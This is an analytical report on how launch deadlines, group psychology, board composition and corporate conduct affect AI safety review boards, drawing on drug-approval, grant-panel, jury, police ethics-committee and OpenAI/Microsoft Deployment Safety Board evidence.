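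### Drugs approved just before a deadline

There is too little data to measure how deadline pressure affects the safety of AI models. Companies have launched too few major models, and nobody has counted the resulting harms consistently enough. Drug regulators, by contrast, have approved hundreds of products and keep records of what went wrong.

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in return for faster decisions. The agency promised to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. No law forces it to meet these deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, but average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

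*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. It found that 14% of the drugs approved close to the deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the agency's most serious kind, compared with 3% of the others.

The FDA could not reproduce these figures. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that a senior official, Douglas Throckmorton, called the differences between the two sets of data considerable. He also said that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline. If so, the "other" drugs used for comparison would be a small and perhaps unusual group. In Carpenter's data, only 88 of 314 drugs were approved in the period before the deadline, so the two sides apparently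 disagreed even about when the approvals had happened.

Carpenter published a correction that July. He acknowledged that his team had left out four or five black box warnings but said that the FDA had missed many as well, and he put his raw data online. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures:

| | Close to the deadline | Other drugs |
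|---|---|---|
| Drugs approved, 1993–2005 | 88 | 226 |
| Later safety problem, first version | 14% | 3% |
| Later safety problem, revised | 15% | 5% |

The revised rates amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. The relative risk fell from nearly five to three. The signal is real, but the sample is small enough that a few more corrections could change the relative risk again.

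A larger difficulty is that the deadline may not have caused the problems. Reviewers might approve obviously safe drugs early and spend the whole period on doubtful ones, in which case the late approvals would have had more problems even without any hurry. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, and again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that these approvals had more safety problems. They also examined the FDA's advisory committees and suggested that deadlines may impair deliberation late in a review. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli disputed the analysis.

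In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) studied drug approvals in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, when regulators want to finish pending work although no rule requires it. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary of the work, 18.64% of approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, compared with about 8.5% if approvals were spread evenly. Drugs approved just before these informal deadlines had more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the link was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most. How hard a drug is to review has little to do with the calendar, so hurry is a more plausible explanation than difficulty, though regulators may still choose which files to finish before a holiday.

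None of these figures can be applied to AI. The FDA can meet its deadline by refusing a drug, but a company can meet a launch date only if the reviewers approve. The date therefore pushes reviewers toward approval, and at OpenAI they work for the company that wants to launch. Both differences suggest that a launch date would distort a review more than the FDA's deadlines do. However, a company can often change an AI system within days of release, whereas a drug's harms may take years to notice.

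### Escalation of commitment

C leaves out money that is gone either way, but people sometimes count it when they decide. Psychologists use the term *escalation of commitment* for the tendency to invest more in a failing course of action, especially one the person chose.

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) reports the classic experiment on how people respond when their own decisions fail. Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive with research money to invest. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, and the rest were told that somebody else had chosen. Staw then told them that the chosen division had since done well or badly, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two. Bad results increased investment only among students who had made the first choice themselves. Those students gave the failing division about $13 million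 on average, while the other three groups gave the chosen division about $8 million to $9 million.

Later results are mixed. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, ran seven comparisons on marketing decisions with 365 participants and found little sign of the effect. A meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), pooled several decades of studies and found that responsibility for the first decision increases escalation on average. The tendency is probably real, but a particular executive may not show it, as when Altman gave up adult mode five months after promising it in public.

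People who chose a failing project tend to invest more in it than people who had it chosen for them, and the usual explanation is that they want to justify themselves. *Preference-Based Escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) proposes a simpler one. People who choose an option generally liked it from the start, while those who are assigned it include some who would have preferred the alternative. In the paper's experiments, this difference in preferences accounted for the effect of responsibility. If this explanation is right, a company gains little by passing a troubled launch to an executive who didn't start it, unless that executive also had doubts about the product.

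## What knowing the expected answer does to board members

Board members can tell from a public launch date which answer the company hopes for. The worked model simply assumed that knowing this could make them look less carefully and so roughly halve the value of their review. Psychologists have studied, mostly in experiments with students, whether people handle evidence worse once they know what others think.

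Suppose a child psychologist, a security engineer and a lawyer sit on a review board that must decide whether a company should launch a chatbot now or delay it. If the psychologist knows which answer is expected, that could do damage when she reads the file, speaks at the meeting, listens to her colleagues or votes.

### A decision that no member can get right alone

Suppose eleven equally important facts bear on the decision. Four favour launching and seven favour delay. The product team's summary, which every member has read, gives the four reasons to launch and one reason to delay. Each member knows two more reasons for delay from their own field.

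| | Psychologist | Engineer | Lawyer | Board together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons to launch, known to all | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reason to delay, known to all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reasons to delay, known to one member | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Balance | Launch, 4 to 3 | Launch, 4 to 3 | Launch, 4 to 3 | Delay, 7 to 4 |

All three arrive in favour of launching, and an immediate vote would be unanimous. They will see that delay is better only if they tell one another what they know. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. The case is deliberately hard, but it is plausible for a board of specialists, because a company recruits each of them for knowledge the others don't have.

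The numbers come from the classic experiment on the problem, in Stasser and Titus's *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Students in groups of four chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, the other two had four each, and each of the three had four bad points. When every member had read all the information, 15 of 18 groups (83%) chose A.

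In the other groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Together the members still had all the information, and the experimenters had warned them that their information might differ. Only 7 of 38 groups (18%) chose A. Discussion tended to strengthen the opinions members had brought with them. Where the split favoured candidate B, for example, B's support rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% afterwards.

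Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles in 2012. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, an article on a later experiment of this kind, their main finding was that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when everybody had all of them. The article adds that larger groups typically talk for longer and spend a greater share of the discussion on facts everyone knows, without necessarily bringing out more of the facts that only some members know. Adding a fourth specialist to the chatbot board might therefore not help.

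Boards can miss the better option, then, even if nobody has told them what to expect. Foreknowledge matters if it makes this worse.

### Reading the file

Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, ran four experiments on this question. In the early experiments, participants read instead of talking, much as board members read a file before a meeting. As Jarrett (2010) describes in *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*, each participant first read some of the information about several job candidates. The experimenters then told some participants, but not others, which candidates the other group members preferred. Finally, everyone read the information that the other members had supposedly received, which was enough to identify the best candidate.

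The experimenters invented the preferences, so they could control exactly what each person believed about the group. In one version, participants played an airline's hiring committee and chose a pilot from four applicants.

Participants who had learned the others' preferences were less likely to find the best candidate and did worse on a memory test of what they had read. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt concluded that these participants made poorer decisions because they had paid less attention to the new information. The first two experiments ruled out two other explanations: that learning others' preferences makes people defend their own choice, and that it gives them more to process.

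In the third experiment, one of the other members supposedly favoured the right candidate, but learning the group's preferences still led to worse decisions. In the fourth, 180 students discussed the candidates face to face in groups of three. Again, groups that began by exchanging preferences made worse decisions. Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90% of group discussions start this way.

strategy+business' *Listen First, Comment Later* attributes the result to people stating their own opinions, but the experiments varied what participants learned about other people's. A board member who has said nothing could therefore still read less carefully after a colleague emails to say that the launch looks fine.

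A related experiment gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation*, analysed the decisions of 116 students choosing between two applicants for a travel agency job. Each student read one sheet of information and stated a preference. The experimenters then told some students that two of the other three group members agreed with them, told others that all three disagreed, and told the rest nothing about the others' preferences. Everybody then read three more sheets, which always showed that the applicant they had not chosen was better.

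| What students believed about the other three members | Share who chose the better applicant |
|---|---|
| Two agreed with them and one disagreed | 22% |
| Nothing | 53% |
| All three disagreed with them | 56% |

Knowing the others' preferences made students do worse when most of those preferences matched their own. Students who believed they were alone in their preference did no worse than those who knew nothing, but this may overstate how well they judged. Some may have simply followed the majority, which was always right in this experiment. On a real board, following a mistaken majority would produce the wrong decision.

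The greatest danger for the psychologist is therefore that she leans towards launching after reading the summary and then hears that most of her colleagues do too. If a board's detection rate fell in the same proportion as the students' success, it would drop from 80% to about 33%, and the review in the worked model would be worth about 4 instead of 23. This is only an illustration, because there is no reason to expect the same fall among experts.

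Rothmund and colleagues also told half of the students that one applicant was demonstrably better, and the other half that the choice was a matter of judgement. Students who believed there was a right answer weighed new facts more evenly, but only if they didn't know what the others preferred. The instruction, which was fairly weak, didn't improve their final choices. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a company can't assume that a clear safety threshold will keep board members even-handed once they know what their colleagues prefer.

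### Speaking at the meeting

The two facts that only the psychologist knows are the most useful things she can contribute. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, studied three-person groups that had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that all members knew, but only how much they discussed the other facts affected the quality of their decisions.

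A fact that only one member knows is less likely to come up than one that everyone knows. If each member has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that only the psychologist knows will come up 40% of the time, while one that all three members know will come up 78% of the time, because any of them can raise it.

Reputation may matter as well. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, group members may rate one another as more capable for mentioning facts the others already know. Leaders, experts and other high-status members have less need to impress, and they bring up unshared facts more often. A junior member, or the only outsider on a company's board, could have both the most unusual knowledge and the most to lose by raising it.

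People also choose what to say according to what they already favour. *Do you want to convince me or to be understood?* (Faulmüller, Mojzisch and colleagues, 2012) found that participants working in pairs passed on more facts that supported their own preference, although their task called for an open exchange of information and they had no incentive to favour one side. If expecting the May launch has made the psychologist more favourable to launching, she may leave out her own two reasons for delay without meaning to conceal anything.

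### Judging colleagues' evidence

Even if the board hears all eleven facts, members may judge them unevenly. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, asked participants to choose a job candidate using partial information and then read the transcript of an invented discussion in which every fact came up. Most participants whose initial information was misleading still failed to choose the best candidate. They rated facts that fitted their original choice more highly than facts that contradicted it, and this bias helped explain why they kept to that choice.

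People can do this in good faith. They look harder for mistakes in claims that conflict with what they believe, so they find more of them, and they accept claims they already agree with after little checking. The psychologist might question the engineer closely about a security flaw but quickly accept the product team's assurance that an earlier version caused no trouble. Each of her questions could be reasonable, but the board would still end up with a lopsided view of the evidence.

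In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) saw two problems with the transcript experiment. The invented speakers confirmed facts they had in common, which might have made those facts more convincing, and a dialogue is harder to follow than a list. In their second experiment, they therefore gave participants plain lists of facts about three candidates for a professorship.

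| What participants did | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Read one complete list, then chose | 13 of 15 people (87%) |
| Read three overlapping lists together, then chose | 14 of 18 people (78%) |
| Read one misleading list, stated a preference, read the other two lists, then chose | 4 of 16 people (25%) |
| Read one misleading list each, stated a preference, then decided in groups of three | 1 of 15 groups (7%) |

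The comparison between 78% and 25% is the most informative because both groups read the same three lists, but only one had formed a preference after the first. The groups were small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference also counts against repetition as the full explanation. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* proposes that people give repeated arguments too much weight, but both groups saw the same repetitions.

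A company can give its board an initial preference in much the same way, by announcing a launch date and sending members a favourable summary. The experiments don't test this directly, because participants got their preferences from misleading facts rather than an employer's plans. A member who distrusts the company might initially oppose the launch because of the announcement, and then judge the evidence with the opposite bias.

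### Casting the vote

In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 47 groups began with one candidate ahead, and 43 of them chose that candidate. All seven groups that chose candidate A even though the information was split among members included at least two people who had preferred A from the start. The opinions these students brought to the discussion had largely settled the result before they voted. Measurements from working committees better show how often this happens outside the laboratory.

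The psychologist also has to consider people outside the board, such as the chief executive who receives its advice and may have appointed her. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) studied how people think when they expect to justify their opinions to somebody else. People who knew their audience's opinion, and had not yet committed themselves, moved towards it. Those who didn't know it thought more self-critically and considered objections from several sides. Those who had already taken a position concentrated on defending it.

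Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider research and reached a similar conclusion. Having to answer to somebody encourages careful thought mainly when people learn about it before they make up their minds and don't know what that person wants to hear.

The same psychologist could therefore behave differently depending on what she and the chief executive have already said. If the chief executive has said nothing about the launch, she has reason to prepare for hard questions from both sides. If the chief executive has promised it in public, agreeing takes the least effort. And if she has already told a newspaper that chatbots harm children, she may defend that view against good evidence that the product is safe. A colleague who approved the previous version may likewise defend the launch against good evidence of harm.

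Asking board members for written reasons might achieve little if they are writing for an executive whose wishes they know. They could put their effort into justifying the expected answer, which would make the company's approvals better argued but wouldn't improve its decisions.

A vote also doesn't show whether a member has changed her mind or only her public position. Someone who asks her privately might hear any doubts she still has, but she will have none to report if she has come to believe the reassuring account.

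### From students to review boards

Most of these participants were students choosing between imaginary people, with little to gain or lose. The researchers had also decided in advance which choice was best, usually by counting good and bad points. In a release decision, one serious fault can outweigh ten advantages, and members may reasonably disagree about how serious it is. Experts on a real board know their subject, so they may resist a group's opinion better than students, but they may also face more pressure because they can lose a seat, a salary or a working relationship.

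Members of a standing board know each other, which is probably an advantage. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the culprit in a crime from written clues. When everybody had all the clues, groups of strangers did best. When each person had clues that nobody else had, groups that included people who knew one another did better, because they pooled what they knew. The failure rates among strangers in other experiments may therefore overstate how often a board that has worked together for years would fail.

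The studies are also less independent than their number suggests. Mojzisch or Schulz-Hardt, and often both, worked on every experiment described here on learning other people's preferences and on judging facts by how well they fit one's own. The results agree well, but several come from similar tasks and closely related methods.

OpenAI's wellbeing council unanimously opposed adult mode, which shows that knowing the expected answer doesn't always silence people. Any member who looked to colleagues for guidance would have found support for objecting. Members may also have had firm opinions about emotional dependence on chatbots before they heard of the company's reported plan to go ahead regardless, and knowing what the company wants has the most influence on people who are still undecided.

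### Choosing members who already agree

A board can agree with a company without any member giving way, because the company can choose people who share its outlook. Reappointment can have the same effect even if the original choice was fair.

Suppose half of the qualified candidates are strict and would object to half of a company's launches. The other half are lenient and would object to one launch in ten. The company fills its board at random from this pool, and the board reviews four launches a year. At the end of each year, the company reappoints everyone who objected no more than once and replaces the rest at random from the same pool. Each year, a strict member has a 31% chance of staying, and a lenient one has a 95% chance. On average, strict members would hold 34% of the seats after one year, 24% after two, and about 7% in the long run.

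Nobody in this example threatens a member, and every member votes honestly, so secret ballots wouldn't change the votes on such a board. The company may not even intend the result. It may believe that it is replacing people who raise false alarms, and sometimes it will be right, because a strict reviewer isn't necessarily accurate.

People who consider a product dangerous may also refuse to join its maker's board, and members who lose an important argument may leave. The resignations from Axon's ethics board, for example, removed most of the people likely to object the next time.

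OpenAI's leadership decides each year who stays on the Safety Advisory Group, so it could favour people who agree with it. That doesn't show it has done so, and the company's Safety and Security Committee includes at least one open critic of how AI companies handle risk, Christiano.

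## How often discussion changes a decision in practice

In the hidden-profile experiments, the opinions that students brought to the discussion largely determined the result. Researchers can look for the same pattern in working committees by comparing what members thought beforehand with what the committee decided. But real cases don't have a known best answer, as the experiments did, so researchers usually can't tell whether a change was an improvement. How often a committee changes its mind therefore doesn't show how good its discussions are, since the members may have been right from the start or may be talking themselves into mistakes.

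### Grant panels

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, has panels of scientists score grant applications. Many observers suspected that the panels' discussions had little effect on the scores. *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications* (Martin, Kopstein and Janice, 2010) checked this with 1,395 applications that 61 panels discussed for the January 2009 round. Martin worked for the NIH centre that runs the panels.

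Three members first scored each application independently, from 1.0 for the best to 5.0 for the worst. At the meeting they announced their scores, and the full panel, usually 20 to 35 people, discussed the application. Every member then scored it privately, unlike the FDA's drug advisers, who used to vote one after another. The final score was the average of these private scores.

The average of the three preliminary scores predicted the final score fairly well, with a correlation of 0.78, and 80.2% of final scores fell within the range of the preliminary ones. Members had to explain to the panel any score more than 0.5 outside the reviewers' range, which helped keep final scores close to the preliminary ones. A few applications' scores still changed a lot. One worsened from 1.70 before the meeting to 2.90 after it, and another improved from 2.60 to 1.43.

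Martin and colleagues count a change in score as practically important if it was at least 0.15 and the final score was 1.75 or better, where funding was a realistic prospect. For example, an improvement from 1.60 to 1.45 would lift an application from about the 19th percentile to the 12th. Such changes affected 13.3% of the applications, but this figure is only a rough guide to how many decisions changed. It leaves out the application that fell from 1.70 to 2.90, because its final score was too poor to count, although the discussion may have prevented it from being funded. It also includes changes such as 1.40 to 1.20, which may have made no difference to funding.

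The table groups the applications by their preliminary score. The first row adds up to 101% because of rounding.

| Average score before the meeting | Moved to a better band | Stayed in the same band | Moved to a worse band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00–1.45 | – | 85% | 16% |
| 1.46–1.60 | 34% | 37% | 29% |
| 1.61–1.75 | 26% | 34% | 40% |
| 1.76–3.00 | 13% | 87% | – |

Nearly two thirds of the applications in the middle bands changed band, compared with about one in seven of the others. Many reviewers believed the funding line lay in those middle bands, though Martin and colleagues say these reviewers were often wrong.

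Discussion seems to change more outcomes near the line mainly because a smaller movement is enough there, not because panels argue harder over borderline cases. Each middle band is only 0.15 wide, and large movements were no more common in those bands. About a quarter of the applications that ended in the middle bands had moved by 0.15 or more, compared with 29% of those that ended in the best band and 58% of those that ended in the worst.

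The panels did not discuss about half of the applications in that round, because they agreed unanimously that these were uncompetitive. If the 13.3% holds for all the applications they did discuss, discussion made an important difference to roughly 7% of all applications.

Another problem is that three people gave the preliminary scores and the whole panel gave the final one. Suppose three reviewers score an application 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, and keep those scores after the discussion. If the other 22 members each give it 1.5, the final score is 1.48, which is worse than the preliminary average by 0.18, enough to count as an important change. Martin and colleagues couldn't separate this effect from real changes of mind, because the NIH didn't record the scores that the three reviewers announced after the discussion.

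Adding scorers can change a result without any discussion. At the University of California, Irvine, scientists and people from outside the university separately scored proposals for small research grants. Nineteen proposals went forward on the scientists' scores alone. Treem, Schneider and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the potential role of community engagement in evaluating clinical and translational science grant proposals*, found that four of the 19 would have been different if the outsiders' scores had counted too.

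This effect was probably weaker at the NIH. Panel members who haven't reviewed an application usually give it much the same score as those who have, according to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020). The paper also cites estimates that 10–13% of proposals cross the funding line after discussion, which is closer to a count of changed decisions.

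Gallo and colleagues surveyed 671 people who had recently served on grant panels. Most thought the discussion had affected the outcome, though fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted had replied. One respondent wrote that discussions "change very few minds among reviewers" and probably only inform the other members. Both opinions could be correct, because if most of the panel hasn't read an application closely, the discussion can decide its score without changing any reviewer's mind.

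### First ballots in juries

Juries allow a cleaner comparison, because the same twelve people vote at the beginning and end of deliberation. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reconstructed the first ballot in 225 criminal trials by interviewing jurors afterwards.

| Votes to convict on the first ballot | Number of juries | Acquitted | Failed to agree | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
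| None | 26 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1–5 | 41 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| 6 | 10 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 7–11 | 105 | 5% | 9% | 86% |
| 12 | 43 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In 146 of these trials, the jury's first ballot had a majority but was not unanimous. The majority's verdict prevailed in about 87% of them, the jury failed to agree in about 9%, and the minority persuaded the majority in only 4%. Kalven and Zeisel concluded that jurors nearly always decide the case before they deliberate.

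However, the first ballot may come quite late. Marla Sandys and Ronald Dillehay tested the claim in *First-Ballot Votes, Predeliberation Dispositions, and Final Verdicts in Jury Trials* (1995) by interviewing former Kentucky jurors. They too found that the first majority usually prevailed, but the juries had talked for about 45 minutes on average before voting. Some jurors had presumably changed their minds by then, and a table like Kalven and Zeisel's would not show those changes. Jurors who have just agreed on a verdict may also remember supporting it sooner than they did.

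A majority may win without pressuring anyone, because evidence that convinces ten jurors right away will often convince the other two after more thought.

Juries also have fewer choices than review boards. They can't ask for another month of tests or restrict a product to adults, so a juror in the minority can gain little without persuading the others to reach the opposite verdict.

### Minutes of company boards

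Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach (2013), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, looked for smaller effects of this kind in the minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a substantial stake. Minutes don't show what directors thought beforehand, so they compared the boards' decisions with the chief executive's position.

The directors disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5% of the issues they discussed. They asked for more information or an update on 8%, and took the initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or didn't vote in line with the chief executive.

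The same minutes can therefore make a board look almost passive or fairly active, depending on whether one counts disagreements per issue or any intervention per meeting. Neither figure measures how often the directors changed a decision. A request for information might postpone a project or have no effect. A chief executive who expects resistance may also drop a proposal before the meeting, leaving nothing in the minutes. Companies with a large government shareholder may have unusual boards.

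The directors had only one option to consider on 99% of the issues. A company puts its review board in the same position when it asks whether to approve a May launch without preparing a later or more limited one. The board's members can object to the May launch, but they have no alternative to compare it with.

### An ethics committee for police algorithms

West Midlands Police, an English force, has had an ethics committee for data analysis and AI since 2019. It reviews tools that the force's Data Analytics Lab develops, such as models that predict who will commit serious crimes, and occasionally national projects. The committee can ask for more information before it advises the police to approve a project, approve it with minor or major amendments, or reject it. The chief constable makes the decision. An elected Police and Crime Commissioner, who oversees the force, publishes most of the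 committee's papers and minutes.

Marion Oswald, who has chaired the committee since it began, reports in *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (2022) that the committee reviewed 18 projects between April 2019 and September 2020. It advised against one, a national model called Most Serious Violence that was intended to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife. At best, the model was correct for 38% of the people it flagged.

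The Lab itself abandoned another of the 18 after failing to find a reliable link between violence and reports of tension in a community. The committee gave no advice on it "as project discontinued", according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *01072020 EC Minutes and Advice* (2020), but praised the Lab for being willing to stop.

The outcome of the other 16 is harder to establish. Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues found in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (2024) that no public document systematically records whether the police followed the committee's recommendations. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the committee's *change rate*, the share of reviews after which a decision, its conditions or its timing differ from what the police had planned.

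To learn more, Oswald and colleagues interviewed ten committee members, six people from the police and the Lab, and ten community representatives. The table combines some of their cases with others from the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *26032020 EC Responses and Advice* (2020) and the West Midlands Police Ethics Panel's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*. (The committee is now called a panel.)

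| Project | The committee's concern or request | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Most Serious Violence | Stop the project | The police shelved it |
| Model predicting which offenders will turn to serious crime | Possible bias in stop-and-search records | The Lab removed searches that had found nothing |
| Analysis of modern slavery | Obtain outside legal advice | The project team saw no clear benefit in separate advice at that stage |
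| Chatbot for non-emergency calls | Tell callers it isn't human, and plan for calls it can't handle | The police did the first and let callers bypass it to reach a person |
| Model identifying high-risk stalking cases | Return after further development | Unclear |

The committee did change some projects, but mostly it changed how the police built a tool rather than whether they built it. One police interviewee couldn't think of a recommendation they had ignored. But a committee member said the Lab's revisions didn't necessarily solve the problems members had raised.

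Even the clearest successes have more than one possible cause. A police interviewee said the force shelved the Most Serious Violence model partly because of the committee's objections, but a coding error had also made the model look more accurate than it was.

The history of the offender model is more complicated. One committee member recalled that the committee had persuaded the Lab to use data only about people who had been charged with an offence. But the minutes and briefing papers suggest that the model had never included people who were only suspects. In November 2022, the Lab presented an internal evaluation that recommended adding them. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee minutes and advice 10.05.23* (2023) records that the committee was uneasy and asked for a case study showing how this would improve the model. The Lab and the committee were still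 discussing the change in June 2024. The member may have been wrong about how the restriction came about, but the committee's questions probably helped to keep it in place for another year and a half.

The committee may also have missed a fall in the same model's precision. Between September 2021 and April 2022, the model was right about only 38% of the people it flagged, which was also the best that Most Serious Violence had reached. Its overall accuracy was still 92%, because most offenders don't go on to commit serious crimes and the model correctly left most of them unflagged. Oswald and colleagues found no comment on the fall in the minutes of the November 2022 meeting or later ones. The two models had different purposes, the minutes are brief, and a rebuilt version was already doing better, so members may have had good reason to let it pass. But they may also have overlooked it among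 more reassuring figures.

The chief constable had settled some questions before the committee met. When members asked whether the police should use drones at all, a police interviewee considered this outside their role because "that kind of decision has already been made". The committee was supposed to advise on a particular model involving drones. People with the authority to reopen such a decision may also have been absent. *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2024) records the chair asking whether a senior police representative will attend future meetings.

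But another police interviewee had the opposite complaint, that colleagues were keeping finished tools out of use while they waited for permission they didn't need. An advisory committee can evidently delay a project if staff treat its advice as binding.

Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the committee. Oswald led the interview study while chairing the committee, and the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2023) minutes list her co-author Claire Paterson-Young as a member. The annual report is an official account of the panel's work. But the interviews contain plenty of criticism from both sides, which makes the favourable remarks more credible.

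West Midlands Police disclosed in December 2025 that it was using four machine-learning models. That number doesn't give an approval rate either, because many of the projects the committee reviewed were studies of crime data rather than tools for daily use.

### Thinking before the meeting

These comparisons may miss changes of mind that happen before the discussion. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer (2003) argued that much of deliberation happens inside people's heads, before a group starts to talk. They studied twelve Australians who spent several days considering the future of a rough road through rainforest in Queensland. The participants visited the area, received background information and heard from witnesses before they deliberated as a group. Their attitudes changed more during this information stage than during the discussion.

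If Goodin and Niemeyer are right, the NIH's correlation of 0.78 is less worrying than it seems, because the reviewers had examined each application before giving their preliminary scores. If a reviewer started out impressed by a famous applicant and then found a serious flaw in the method, reading the application had already corrected that first impression, even if the meeting added nothing. The applications that were never discussed were ruled out at this earlier stage alone.

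Something similar seems to happen in the West Midlands, where Oswald and colleagues report that the Lab now anticipates the committee's concerns when it starts a project. When a proposal passes without argument, the Lab may therefore have changed it months earlier. The minutes would not show this, and the committee could equally have approved the proposal because its members had given up objecting.

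Goodin and Niemeyer's evidence is limited because it comes from one group of twelve people. The information stage came first, when participants had the most to learn. They went through much of it together, so their thinking wasn't entirely private. They also knew they would have to discuss the road with one another later, which may have made them think harder. If a company abolished its board's meetings because they seldom changed anything, members might read the files less carefully.

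Board members also can't learn by thinking alone what only a colleague knows. The three specialists on the imaginary chatbot board could each have spent a week thinking about what they knew and still have come to the meeting in favour of launching.

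## What happens when a board objects or is left out

Suppose the three specialists on the imaginary chatbot board share what they know and agree that the company should delay the launch. The company will still launch on the announced date unless someone with the authority to change the date does so. That person may disagree with the board, or may have no duty to read its advice. A company can also avoid an objection by never sending the board the file.

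Companies have done all of these things. Some have also stopped a release, although it is often unclear whether a board was involved.

### When nobody asks the board

Much of what outsiders know about skipped reviews concerns the Deployment Safety Board, through which OpenAI and Microsoft jointly reviewed new models. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and built OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company could release a model to the public before the board had reviewed it.

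In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on Bing users in India without their knowledge. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated the test for The New Yorker, using internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises their article, OpenAI had advised against the test and the joint board had not cleared it. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

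Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

What Altman knew is less clear. Madhyamam also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it. Perhaps junior staff gave the advice without telling their superiors, in which case Altman could hardly have informed the directors. Either way, Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's approval, and Hilton's remark suggests that the company faced no consequences.

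That winter, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this story from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, which draws on insiders' accounts. Altman may have misled the directors, or he may have misunderstood what the joint board had decided. A false report of approval can be worse for directors than no review, because they have less reason to ask about a feature that has supposedly passed than about one that nobody has examined.

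Only one of the allegations about the joint board comes from sworn testimony. On 6 May 2026, a California court watched a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her account that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the joint board. A lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, and she said no. Murati sent the model through the board anyway.

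Peters takes this to mean that Altman lied, but Murati's answer would also fit a chief executive who had misunderstood his lawyers. Asked elsewhere in the deposition whether Altman had been honest with her by the autumn of 2023, she replied "not always", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Murati now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, which is a reason for caution, though she also risked prosecution if she lied.

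| | What somebody claimed | What the joint board had reportedly done | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | Microsoft: the test didn't use GPT-4 | Had not cleared the test | Press investigation, and Microsoft's later confirmation |
| Three GPT-4 features | Altman to the directors: all three had approval | Approved one | Book based on insiders' accounts |
| Model said to be exempt | Altman to Murati: the lawyers had said no review was needed | Received the model because Murati sent it | Sworn testimony |

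### The replies and the trial

The court heard Murati's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, accused them of betraying its nonprofit mission.

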